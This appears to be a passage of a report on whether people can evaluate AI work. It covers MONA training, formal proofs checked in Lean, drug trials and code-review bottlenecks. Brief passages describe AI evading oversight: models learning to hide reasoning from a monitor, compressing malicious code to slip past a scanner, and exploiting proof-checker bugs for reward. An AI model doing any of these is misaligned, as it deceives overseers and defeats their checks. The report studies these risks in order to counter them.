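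Farquhar and colleagues wrote of the AI systems of 2025 that "we do not recommend that today's systems be trained with MONA". They thought those systems were too weak, and their uses too low-stakes, to justify the method's drawbacks, and advised developers to improve their monitoring first. They expected monitoring to become insufficient later. For instance, if training penalises a capable AI whenever a scanner catches its malicious code, the AI might learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it.

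One piece of their advice did apply immediately. Developers who include a monitor's verdict in the reward should not also train on the total reward for the whole task, unless they are willing to tolerate hidden reasoning. The loan task had shown that even a small model could learn to hide its reasoning. The case for waiting to adopt the rest of MONA has since weakened, because agents are more capable and people trust them with more.

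Even so, no developer appears to have published a test of MONA on a realistic agent that works for hours or days. The original team had wanted to run one. Lindner said they began with more complex settings but couldn't get reinforcement learning over many steps to work well on the language models of the time, with or without MONA. He expected this kind of training to be much easier by 2025, but Heath's study again used the grid environment.

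Caleb Biddulph, one of MONA's creators, has since worked on a method that lets the AI learn from results and tries to make what it learns readable. In Biddulph and Carroll (2026), *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, training changes the model's written instructions but not its weights. When the reward had a loophole, the resulting instructions described in plain language how to exploit it. Deleting those lines made the model behave better and kept the legitimate performance gains.

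An overseer using this method judges a page of instructions instead of every action, which could be much less work. But everything an AI might usefully learn may not fit on the page. Biddulph and Carroll also had a second model, trained by reinforcement learning, help write the instructions, which combined some of the power of ordinary training with readable text. The loan task is a reason to check whether such a model can learn to hide a strategy in instructions that look innocent.

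## Can people evaluate mathematics done by AI?

MONA gives up good strategies that overseers can't understand, because overseers can't reliably tell them from bad ones. Mathematicians can reliably tell a valid proof from an invalid one, because a computer can check every step, even when the proof is far beyond anything they could have found or can even follow. This makes mathematics the strongest case for thinking that AI work people can evaluate is enough.

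Mathematics is easier to evaluate than work in most other fields. In his lecture slides *Math 2.0* (2026), Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, observes that mathematicians broadly agree on what counts as a correct proof, even though they disagree about which problems are interesting. Proofs also need no experiments or data from the outside world. Tao thinks this is partly why AI companies put mathematics ahead of other applications.

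### What a proof checker verifies

A formal proof includes every step, even those that a journal proof leaves for experts to fill in. Its author writes it in a language such as Lean, and a program checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by the rules of logic. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how they found it.

Until recently, writing a formal proof was too much work for most theorems. According to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines long.

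Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to judge whether the statement means what they intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, illustrates this with a faulty version of Fermat's theorem. The theorem states that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. The faulty version uses "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Because this version is false, nobody could prove it, and people would soon notice the mistake. It is more dangerous to accidentally write assumptions that contradict each other, because the statement is then trivially true and Lean will accept a proof of it.

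Sometimes the formal statement is a different theorem from the paper's main result. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Xena estimates that for 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have been misled.

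Tao helped set up a registry of Lean proofs to make it easier to spot when what has been proved differs from its description in ordinary language. In *Palomar* (2026), Tao explains that each entry has a short "challenge file" that people can read and a proof of any length. A program confirms that the proof establishes exactly what the challenge file states. A language model then judges whether the file matches the description, so an AI does the part that most needs human judgment. Tao stresses that the two checks fall well short of peer review.

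A statement is fairly easy to read if its terms are already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, where human experts have checked the definitions, and much harder otherwise. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom Math had its AI agents formalize the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite symmetries, and that statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anybody who claimed to have checked all the important definitions. The best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it. That is decent evidence, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false, but it is strange to rely on a proof to check that a theorem was stated correctly.

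### Why trust rests on a small program

Lean accepts a proof only after a small program called the kernel checks it. People therefore don't have to trust the AI or its reasoning, but they do have to trust the kernel. Some kernel bugs have allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and any statement follows from a contradiction like that.

An AI that earns a reward whenever Lean accepts its proof would earn as much by exploiting a bug in Lean's kernel as by writing a valid proof. Like the rare pattern that fooled the program scoring enzymes, such a bug may turn up in a wide enough search. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, thought that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly prove a false statement this way. Breitner (2026), who works on Lean, recalls in *Riemann con leche* that the number of bugs found in Lean's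 kernel and other checkers spiked briefly in 2026, after AI models became very good at finding them. But he had not seen an AI agent try to exploit one unless asked to.

One defence is to run the same proof through several checkers written by different people, since a false proof would then pass only if every checker had a bug. That doesn't help if Lean's logic itself is flawed. Breitner therefore built con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a false theorem. People still have to trust the computer that checked this proof, and the proof's assumption that set theory is sound, which most mathematicians already accept.

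### One day for the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Roughly, it is the claim that the number of primes up to *n* is as close to its expected value as it would be if each number *x* had an independent 1/ln(*x*) chance of being prime. If the hypothesis is true, the difference is never much larger than the square root of *n*.

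On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Anthropic's Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line a second, without stopping, would take more than six months. Alpöge had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around it.

The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities announced that they had "full confidence" in the proof. They gave four reasons:

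- The statement was right. It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
- The code compiled without errors for dozens of people, who all got the same exported proof.
- The code proved that statement. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that depended only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched Alpöge's theorem.
- Several checkers accepted the proof, including Lean's kernel and con-leche. They worked from an inert copy, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

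The statement that people had to get right is about one line long. It says that every zero of the Riemann zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Computers checked the proof itself. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that one independent checker took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads and con-leche took just over three minutes on 64. Sutherland also confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out the simple cheat of assuming the answer as an extra axiom.

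Understanding the proof is taking longer. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides the proof into one hard estimate and two better-understood steps. The estimate limits how far a weighted count of primes can rise above its expected value over certain long stretches of numbers. A zero of the zeta function with real part above 1/2 would make the count exceed that limit, so no such zero exists. The nontrivial zeros are symmetric about the line with real part 1/2, so none can lie on the other side of it either.

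The guides people have written so far don't prove the hard estimate. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page draft written with the help of three AI systems, reduces the estimate to 13 hypotheses and proves none of them outright. On 2 December, Holtz (2026) gave a much shorter derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, but it also leaves the key arithmetic bound unproved. Twelve days after the announcement, readers could learn from these accounts why the estimate implies the Riemann hypothesis, but they still had to rely on the Lean proof for the estimate itself.

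Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can "explain and distill and reconstruct the ideas for themselves", which he thinks will probably take years. It may go faster because AI can help. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a version of about 76,000 lines, under half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein reported the next day that it had passed all the checks, but code of that length still doesn't explain the ideas.

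### Five other results from 2026

How much people understood of other AI results depended a good deal on how they evaluated them.

The Jacobian conjecture was about maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. According to the conjecture, if a certain determinant calculated from the map's derivatives is a nonzero constant, then another polynomial map can undo the first. In July 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable showed that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. A person can check it by calculating the determinant and showing that two different inputs give the same output. Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that it was extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. People could see almost immediately that the conjecture was false, but they couldn't learn from checking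 the counterexample how anyone might have thought of it.

In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *The Decoder* reported the same month that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. People who verify a proof by reading it have to follow the argument, so the mathematicians who evaluated this one also understood it. But it would be impossible to have nine experts check every proof in a release of 722 papers.

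Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened a proof by an internal Anthropic model before publishing it in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* on 5 October 2026. One problem it deals with, 3SUM, is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. Another is to find the shortest routes between all pairs of *n* points in a network. Researchers had assumed that the time needed must grow essentially as *n*² for 3SUM and *n*³ for shortest paths. The paper shows that exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995 are enough. The speed-up is tiny, but it refutes two assumptions that many other results depend on. Improving the proof is better evidence that the researchers understood it than a verdict that it is correct, because it is hard to improve an argument without knowing how it works.

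The Unique Games proof, which OpenAI released a day later, is at the opposite extreme. It implies that for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximation methods is as hard as solving the problem exactly. The paper came with a Lean proof, but Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) the following day that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs in the release. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had spent years on the conjecture, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She asked OpenAI's Astra what one central component was for, and it pieced together an answer from claims scattered throughout the paper. She could already see that the proof used "a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", and suspected that a more natural proof might exist.

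Some of the difficulty in evaluating the Unique Games paper was just bad writing. According to a post by theHigherGeometer (2026) on a social network for mathematicians, somebody asked Claude for a better version and got one. The post also quotes a prediction that people will write enlightening accounts of these proofs, but that this will take time.

Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. OpenAI's formal proof that the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions came out on 26 October, and a committee of five outside experts accepted it in November. The proof leaves open the "mass gap", the other half of a Millennium Prize problem. A committee is useful even when Lean has checked the proof, because it can consider whether the formal definitions capture what physicists mean by the theory. It can also find problems that Lean isn't designed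 to detect. This committee found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind the proof, as Douglas, Gross and colleagues reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026).

### Truth, understanding and the choice of questions

People want to know which theorems are true, to understand why, and to choose questions worth asking. AI that people can evaluate already shows which theorems are true, and people who rely on it can nearly keep up with a rival who accepts unchecked work. If OpenAI had released only machine-checked results in October, it would have had fewer to announce. But mathematicians would have had to check the others anyway, and by mid-November three of the papers without Lean code had been retracted because of a sign error. Aaronson noted on 20 November that none of the AI results with Lean certificates had needed retracting.

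Knowing that a theorem is true can be useful even to people who can't follow the proof. For example, mathematicians have proved many results that assume the Riemann hypothesis. If the hypothesis were proved, those results would no longer depend on an unproven assumption.

People can use a proof checker to verify a proof that they don't understand. An AI trained only to get proofs past Lean has no more reason to make them readable than DeepSeek-R1 had to make its reasoning readable. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that understanding and usefulness are inseparable, because people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know. This seems too strong for the Riemann hypothesis, since knowing that it is true would be useful even to people who didn't understand the proof. But people could evaluate a proof of it in a day because they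 have understood the question for more than a century. If an AI stated its theorems in terms of concepts that it had invented, people would have to understand those concepts before they could know what it had proved.

AI has changed who chooses the questions and why, though it has not taken over the choice. Tao argues in his slides that solving problems was always a proxy for more valuable long-term goals. It was a good proxy when proofs were scarce, because solving a hard problem usually required insight valuable in itself. Now that proofs are abundant, he thinks blindly maximising the number of solved problems does harm.

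Tao also joined 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in signing a declaration that AI companies damage mathematics by treating its problems as a benchmark. He published the declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, have a similar worry about calls to translate all known mathematics into formal code as quickly as possible. They are optimistic about AI and think a careful, coordinated effort could greatly expand discovery, but they think a poor one would more likely do lasting damage.

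In *After Math* (2026), the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people say chess and Go have been. Tao's slides suggest it isn't, because there is no limit to the number or difficulty of problems, and most at the frontier remain unsolved even after massive computation. Mathematicians also have to decide what to aim for, whereas the goal in chess is fixed. After her first evening with the Unique Games proof, Moshkovitz imagined a future that would be heavenly for people with creative ideas that AI could help them check and carry out.

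## Can experiments stand in for understanding in science and medicine?

Testing an enzyme on a scrap of polyester cloth comes close to certifying that it digests polyester, which a proof checker like Lean can't do. People have to understand the test but not the enzyme, because the reasoning behind its design doesn't affect whether the cloth dissolves.

Medicine has long relied on experiments where understanding is incomplete. Heidari and Mohseni (2026) point out in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* that doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding how it works. Doctors still treat bipolar disorder with lithium, though they don't fully understand how it works either.

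Doctors can use a randomised trial to find out whether a drug works, even if they don't know why it works. Researchers assign patients at random to the drug or a placebo, so the two groups differ at the start only by chance. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug, so their hopes can't favour one group. If the patients on the drug do better by more than chance can plausibly explain, the drug is very probably the reason. This reasoning doesn't depend on how the drug works, so it applies equally well to a drug proposed by a chemist, a folk healer or an AI.

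### Proteins that stick to their targets

Many medicines work by binding to a particular protein in the body and blocking it. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory tests of small proteins that GPT-6.2 had designed to bind to five such targets. OpenAI's partner Onava made and tested 322 designs, and 35 (10.9%) bound to the intended target. According to a Japanese news report, oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), 18 of the 35 bound to IL-17A, a protein involved in inflammation, and only one bound to TrkA, which is involved in pain.

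The failure rate of nearly 90% does little harm here because the test separates the 35 designs that bind from the 287 that don't, so nobody has to predict which will bind. It would be terrible if people had to use the designs untested. The test can also be wrong. If it gave a false positive for one in every 100 designs, about three of the 322 would be false successes. That would hardly matter for IL-17A, but the single success with TrkA would be doubtful until somebody repeated it.

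Other AI systems have had higher success rates, though on different targets, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026) reports success rates of 36% to 88% for small binding proteins designed with specialised models from Biohub, a research organisation. In August, Anthropic published a test in which Claude directed existing specialised models. Vonk (2026), in *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab*, reports that 354 of 1,320 designs bound, with at least one success on 14 of 15 targets. Two outside laboratories made and measured the proteins, so the evidence of binding didn't depend on Claude's reasoning or on Anthropic's opinion of it.

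Such tests are affordable but not free. Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, estimates that Anthropic probably spent over $100,000 on the laboratory work, or at least about $75 per design. Testing the proteins only on a computer would be cheaper, but OpenAI wrote about an earlier project, in *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, that computer tests of protein models are "often of limited value" because it is unclear whether better scores lead to more useful proteins.

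Binding is also only the first requirement for a medicine. A developer still has to find out whether the protein sticks to anything else, stays intact, has the intended effect and is safe. Biohub also tested the effect of its designs for PD-L1, a protein that tumours use to switch off immune cells. Rosetta Commons reports that these designs restored the immune cells' signalling in the laboratory. Each further test gives a better idea of whether the protein would help a patient, but usually takes longer and costs more.

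### A drug for scarred lungs

Rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has gone through far more of these tests. The disease progressively scars the lungs, and its cause is unknown. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose a target, the protein TNIK, and to design a molecule that blocks it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* says the company took roughly 18 months to go from choosing the target to choosing a drug candidate. The company then tested the drug's safety in 78 healthy people.

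Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) report the first trial in patients in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*. They randomly assigned 71 people to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks, and measured how much air each person could breathe out after a deep breath. The 18 patients on the highest single dose gained an average of 98.4 ml, while the 17 on the placebo lost an average of 20.3 ml. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* puts the smallest gain that matters to patients at about 80 ml.

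This is encouraging, but the groups were tiny. The 95% confidence interval was 10.9 to 185.9 ml for patients on the drug and −116.1 to 75.6 ml for those on the placebo. A rough calculation from these intervals puts the difference between the groups at about 119 ml, with a 95% interval from slightly below zero to almost 250 ml, so the apparent benefit could be luck. The trial was designed mainly to check safety, and side effects and other medical problems were about as common in every group. Patients who stopped taking the drug most often did so because of liver problems or diarrhoea.

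A larger trial should settle whether the benefit is real. It will include 320 patients at 47 centres in China and compare how fast their lung capacity declines over 52 weeks (McTiernan, 2026, *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial*). Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient had received a dose, so nobody will complete the year of treatment before September 2027.

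Researchers have a reasonable account of how rentosertib could reduce scarring by blocking TNIK, but they still need the trial. An explanation of why a drug should work is much weaker evidence than a large trial in which it does. McTiernan notes that several well-funded programmes for this disease have failed, and the people who ran them presumably had good explanations too.

### Harms that a trial can miss

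Suppose rentosertib caused fatal liver failure in one patient in 1,000. Even if all 320 people in the new trial took the drug, there would be a 73% chance that none of them had liver failure. Larger trials can detect rarer harms, but they can still miss very rare ones. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) describes late-stage results from nearly 3,000 patients for zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug. A trial that gave a drug to 3,000 people would probably reveal a harm that affects one in 1,000, but would have a 74% chance of missing one that affects one in 10,000.

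Other harms appear only after a trial has ended. From the 1940s, doctors gave many pregnant women a synthetic hormone called DES to prevent miscarriages. In 1971, researchers linked it to a rare vaginal cancer in some of the women's daughters, who were by then in their teens or early twenties. A trial that followed the women only until they gave birth could not have detected the cancers, however many women took part.

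Trials can also miss effects that nobody measures. Xu, Ren and colleagues measured coughing and walking distance as well as lung capacity, but their 12-week trial was too short to show whether the drug helps people live longer. This could become a bigger problem if developers train AIs on trial results. An AI rewarded for raising lung capacity would have no reason to avoid drugs that did so but caused harm the trial didn't measure.

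Doctors can find some of these harms by monitoring patients after a drug goes on sale, which in effect extends the experiment to everyone who takes it. This is acceptable mainly because most harms are limited to those patients, and doctors can stop prescribing the drug.

### When testing is enough

People can rely on testing when they can measure what they care about, when failures are small and reversible, and when results come quickly. Psoriasis, the skin disease that zasocitinib treats, is close to ideal. Doctors can see whether a patient's skin has cleared, and a patient who does badly can usually stop taking the drug. In a direct comparison reported by pharmaphorum, 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 14% on a rival drug. A doctor could choose between the two on that evidence without knowing what either does inside a cell.

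Pulmonary fibrosis is a harder case because the results take a year and some harm may be permanent. But only some of the trial's 320 volunteers get the drug, so a failure would still do little harm compared with the possible benefit.

Slow results are a less serious problem than irreversible failures. If feedback is slow but failures are small, people get the benefit later than they would like. If they can't measure the outcome, they can't tell whether the work succeeded, though they may be able to find a better measure. If a failure would be enormous and permanent, learning by trial and error is too dangerous.

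In medicine, AI work that people can evaluate is probably enough to obtain most of the benefits eventually, but they may come too late for patients who are already ill. Insilico took about 18 months to get from a target to a drug candidate, which has since spent years in trials. A company that trusted its AI's predictions and skipped the trials would reach patients sooner. Regulators generally don't allow this, so a careful company has less reason to fear a careless rival. If an AI correctly predicted the results of many trials, regulators might reasonably accept smaller trials for similar drugs.

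### When the first full test is the real thing

The rule excludes the polyester company's other proposal, a microbe that would live in landfills and digest old clothes. The company could test it in a sealed tank, and then in one full of rubbish. Neither test would show what the microbe does after ten years of evolving and exchanging genes with other bacteria, or whether it would spread to polyester still in use, such as seat belts and fishing nets.

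Suppose the AI adds a genetic switch that kills the microbe outside the landfill, and the switch fails in one cell in 100 million. A test on a million cells would have a 99% chance of finding no failures. But a kilogram of bacteria contains roughly a million billion cells, so about ten million of them would have a broken switch. The company could test more cells, but it would also have to know that the switch fails no more often in the soil than in the laboratory. Only releasing the microbe would test the switch completely, and nobody could recover the microbe afterward.

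Altering the climate raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. Suppose an AI recommends spraying a new kind of particle into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Researchers could release a few kilograms from a balloon to see whether the particles clump together and how much light they reflect. This wouldn't show them how the spraying would affect the monsoon. Rainfall varies so much from year to year that they would probably need years of spraying at something close to full scale to detect a change. They would also have no control group, because there is only one Earth.

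Volcanoes provide some evidence. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 cooled the world by about half a degree Celsius for a year or two, and researchers can check whether their climate models reproduce that cooling. But a single eruption is a poor guide to the effects of spraying a different particle for decades.

In cases like these, people have to decide largely on the strength of an argument, so it matters much more whether they can follow it. Giving real power to an AI much more capable than people may be another case. People can sometimes avoid the problem by getting the same benefit another way. If the company uses the enzyme without the microbe, it will have to collect the clothes and pay for factories, but it can test every stage and stop if something goes wrong. Nobody has found an equally obvious alternative for projects that affect the whole atmosphere.

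### Do people need explanations as well as cures?

Even a successful test can leave people with a result they can't explain. Heidari, a machine learning researcher, and Mohseni, a philosopher of science, imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains its answers. They say most people would use the answers and should. But they argue that one indispensable aim of science is for people to understand the world, and that an archive of correct findings nobody can explain does not achieve this.

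Heidari and Mohseni use "understanding" to mean something that a community has and passes on. Its members can explain findings, challenge them and reject them if necessary, and they keep the skills to do so without depending on a particular AI. No individual has to understand everything. Heidari and Mohseni argue that understanding matters because it is valuable in itself, because it helps people foresee and correct failures, and because people can't really decide together about things they don't understand.

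The obvious objection to requiring human understanding is that patients need cures more than explanations. If AI could cure a disease years sooner, insisting that people understand every step would let patients die who could have been saved. Heidari and Mohseni largely accept this. They would let doctors use any treatment that has succeeded in trials, as long as it is labeled in the scientific record as verified but not yet understood and researchers then try to explain it. In exceptional emergencies, they would also let AI do research that people don't understand, provided that the people affected or their representatives agree to this openly and democratically, and the results get priority for later explanation.

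The remaining, smaller disagreement is about how much to spend on explaining treatments that already work. Heidari and Mohseni admit that money spent this way can't be used to find new treatments. Their first reason probably wouldn't persuade somebody whose lungs are failing. Their second might, because explanations can lead to better treatments. If rentosertib damages the liver because it blocks TNIK, every drug with the same target may do so too. If the damage comes from some other property of the molecule, a chemist may be able to design a safer one. A trial that only counts liver problems can't show which explanation is right.

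Heidari and Mohseni also argue that people need understanding to check an AI independently. That seems too strong where experiments are possible, because a doctor who doesn't understand a drug can still run a trial of it. But somebody has to understand the trial, because if an AI also chose the outcome to measure, selected the patients and interpreted the data, the doctor would have little independent evidence.

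They would give priority to explaining findings "whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse". A drug that has passed its trials can be used before anyone explains how it works, but the landfill microbe would have to be explained before its release, because no trial could have verified that releasing it was safe.

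## Does human review cap the economic gains?

Most paid work doesn't need a trial the way a new drug does. A colleague can check a translation, a set of accounts or a piece of software within hours or days. As AI produces more of this work, the obvious limit is how much people have time to check.

### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Suppose people spend a share *h* of the time on a job reviewing the work, and the remaining share, 1 − *h*, doing it. AI then does the second part *a* times as fast, while review takes as long as before. A job that used to take one day now takes *h* + (1 − *h*)/*a* days, so the overall speed-up is

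1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*a*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used similar reasoning in 1967 about the gains from adding processors to a computer.

| Share of time spent on review | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI 1,000 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

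If human review takes up a fraction *h* of the time a task took before AI, and review doesn't get faster, AI can't speed up the whole task by more than a factor of 1/*h*. When *h* is 30%, making an AI 1,000 times as fast instead of 100 saves almost no additional time.

Even these gains depend on people changing jobs. In a team of nine programmers and one full-time reviewer, *h* is 0.1. If AI makes the programmers 100 times as fast but everyone keeps the same role, the team finishes no more work than before, because the reviewer was already busy all day. To get a ninefold gain, eight of the programmers have to become reviewers.

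Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of growth around the limits of human review. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially, while the cost of verifying the result stays near the price of human time and experience. Firms can safely automate tasks that are cheap both to automate and to verify. Catalini, Hui and Wu expect firms to also use unchecked AI on tasks that cost too much to verify, because each firm keeps the savings while other people bear much of the risk. Measured output would then grow faster than the value people get from it.

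Catalini and colleagues also worry about where future reviewers will come from. People learn to judge work by first doing its routine parts, which firms are automating. They cite an earlier finding that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to others.

Even if AI did 99% of the work, the remaining 1% of human oversight would limit output to 100 times its current level. That limit still allows a large gain, since an economy growing at 3% a year would take about 156 years to become 100 times as large. The potential gain therefore depends heavily on whether *h*, the share of work left to humans, is closer to 1% or to 30%.

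### What happened at software companies

Software is the best place to look for evidence on whether human review limits the gains, because AI already writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, and programmers leave dated records of their work. A programmer usually submits a change as a "pull request", which a colleague reviews before it joins the main code.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. With autonomous agents, developers saved 180% more changes to their code, but the gains shrank at each later stage. For the previous generation of tools, Quartz (2026) reports that lines of code rose by 741%, code submitted for review by 65%, and finished releases by only 20%.

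Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, so if AI effort becomes 10% cheaper relative to human effort, producers use only about 2.5% more of it per hour of human work. With an elasticity of zero, producers would have to use the two in fixed proportions, as in the formula.

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) compared firms before and after they adopted coding agents, using firms that adopted at other times or not at all as a control. In the August version, which covers 718 firms, agents raised lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23% but had no significant effect on the amount of finished work, a gap that Chen and Stratton traced to review.

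The paper's November update uses data from 655 firms up to August 2026. Woodruff (2026) reports in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* that this version found 44% more lines of code, 35.7% more pull requests and 13.7% more finished tasks, though the last result was borderline. Pull requests waited about 60% longer for a reviewer, and reviews took 58.5% longer. If review slows by that much, the speed-up for a team with *h* = 0.1 and *a* = 100 falls from about 9 to about 6.

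The firms did shift people towards reviewing. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and on review rose by 43.4%. But 82.8% of reviews were by somebody who already knew the code, and a firm can't hire such people from outside. Bug reports per developer didn't change significantly. Woodruff had written that most teams respond to the extra code by approving it without properly checking it. He took this result as evidence that he had been wrong and that reviewers were catching the extra mistakes.

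In June 2025 one company's chief technology officer gave its engineers a year to double the number of pull requests they completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers, who had nearly reached the target by April 2026. By then AI was writing about 90% of the pull requests. Each reviewer was handling twice as many as before, automated review covered more of them than human review did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The rate at which the company later reversed or fixed changes stayed flat.

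That is mildly reassuring, but twice as many changes at the same reversal rate still means about twice as many reversals. Some flaws, such as security holes, can also go unnoticed for years.

Other companies report the same pressure. At Meta, the number of lines in each change rose by 106% in a year and the number of changes per developer by 51%, according to *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026). Each developer therefore produces roughly three times as much code for somebody to review. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 45% of whom named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review, so it had an interest in that answer.

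AI reviewers haven't obviously solved the problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company. Those who used AI for review had no less difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. AI review may save little time, or the people with the longest queues may have been the most likely to try it.

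### Reviewing less, and what can go wrong

A firm can also lower *h* by having people check less of the work, most simply by sampling it. If reviewers read a random tenth of the changes, the speed-up in the example rises from about 9 to about 53. Suppose ten changes in 1,000 are faulty. The reviewers have a 65% chance of catching at least one, but on average nine of the ten will reach customers. That may be acceptable if the fault is a badly placed button, but not if it deletes customers' records.

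In an audit, people examine finished work and records every few months. An auditor may notice a pattern that nobody could see in a single change. Between audits, though, faulty work builds up and other work comes to depend on it.

Automated tests can run on every change at almost no cost, but they miss problems nobody thought to test for. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard benchmark's tests. The AI agents that wrote these changes dated from 2024 and 2025, and had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human programmer would.

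*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that directly measures whether a maintainer would merge a change. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on the second version, from October 2026, the highest score in a comparison that Anthropic published that November. Even the best models therefore produce many changes that a reviewer would need to catch.

Tests are most useful for the kind of work that AI is improving at fastest. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that METR's time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and have reached up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers. Models did worse at work that takes judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that models designed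 AI evaluations for METR's staff, who didn't consider any of them useful. If this pattern continues, tests will replace much of the easy human checking, and people will spend their time on the work that is hardest to review.

If a supplier promises to pay for any failure, the customer has less reason to check the work, which lowers *h* for the customer. Catalini and colleagues expect insuring AI's output to become a valuable business. But an insurer has to know how often the work fails before it can set a price, so somebody still has to verify much of it. And the promise is worth little if a failure costs more than the supplier owns.

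*The End of Code Review* (2026) proposes to cut *h* further by having AI agents do all the review. It argues that agents can serve every purpose of review at lower cost, and that the assurance people get from human review is "illusory". This is hard to reconcile with Chen and Stratton's findings that, after firms adopted agents, reviewers asked for more revisions and bug reports didn't rise even though there was much more code. Catalini and colleagues also warn that AI reviewers can share the blind spots of the AI they review.

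### When the reviewer makes the work worse

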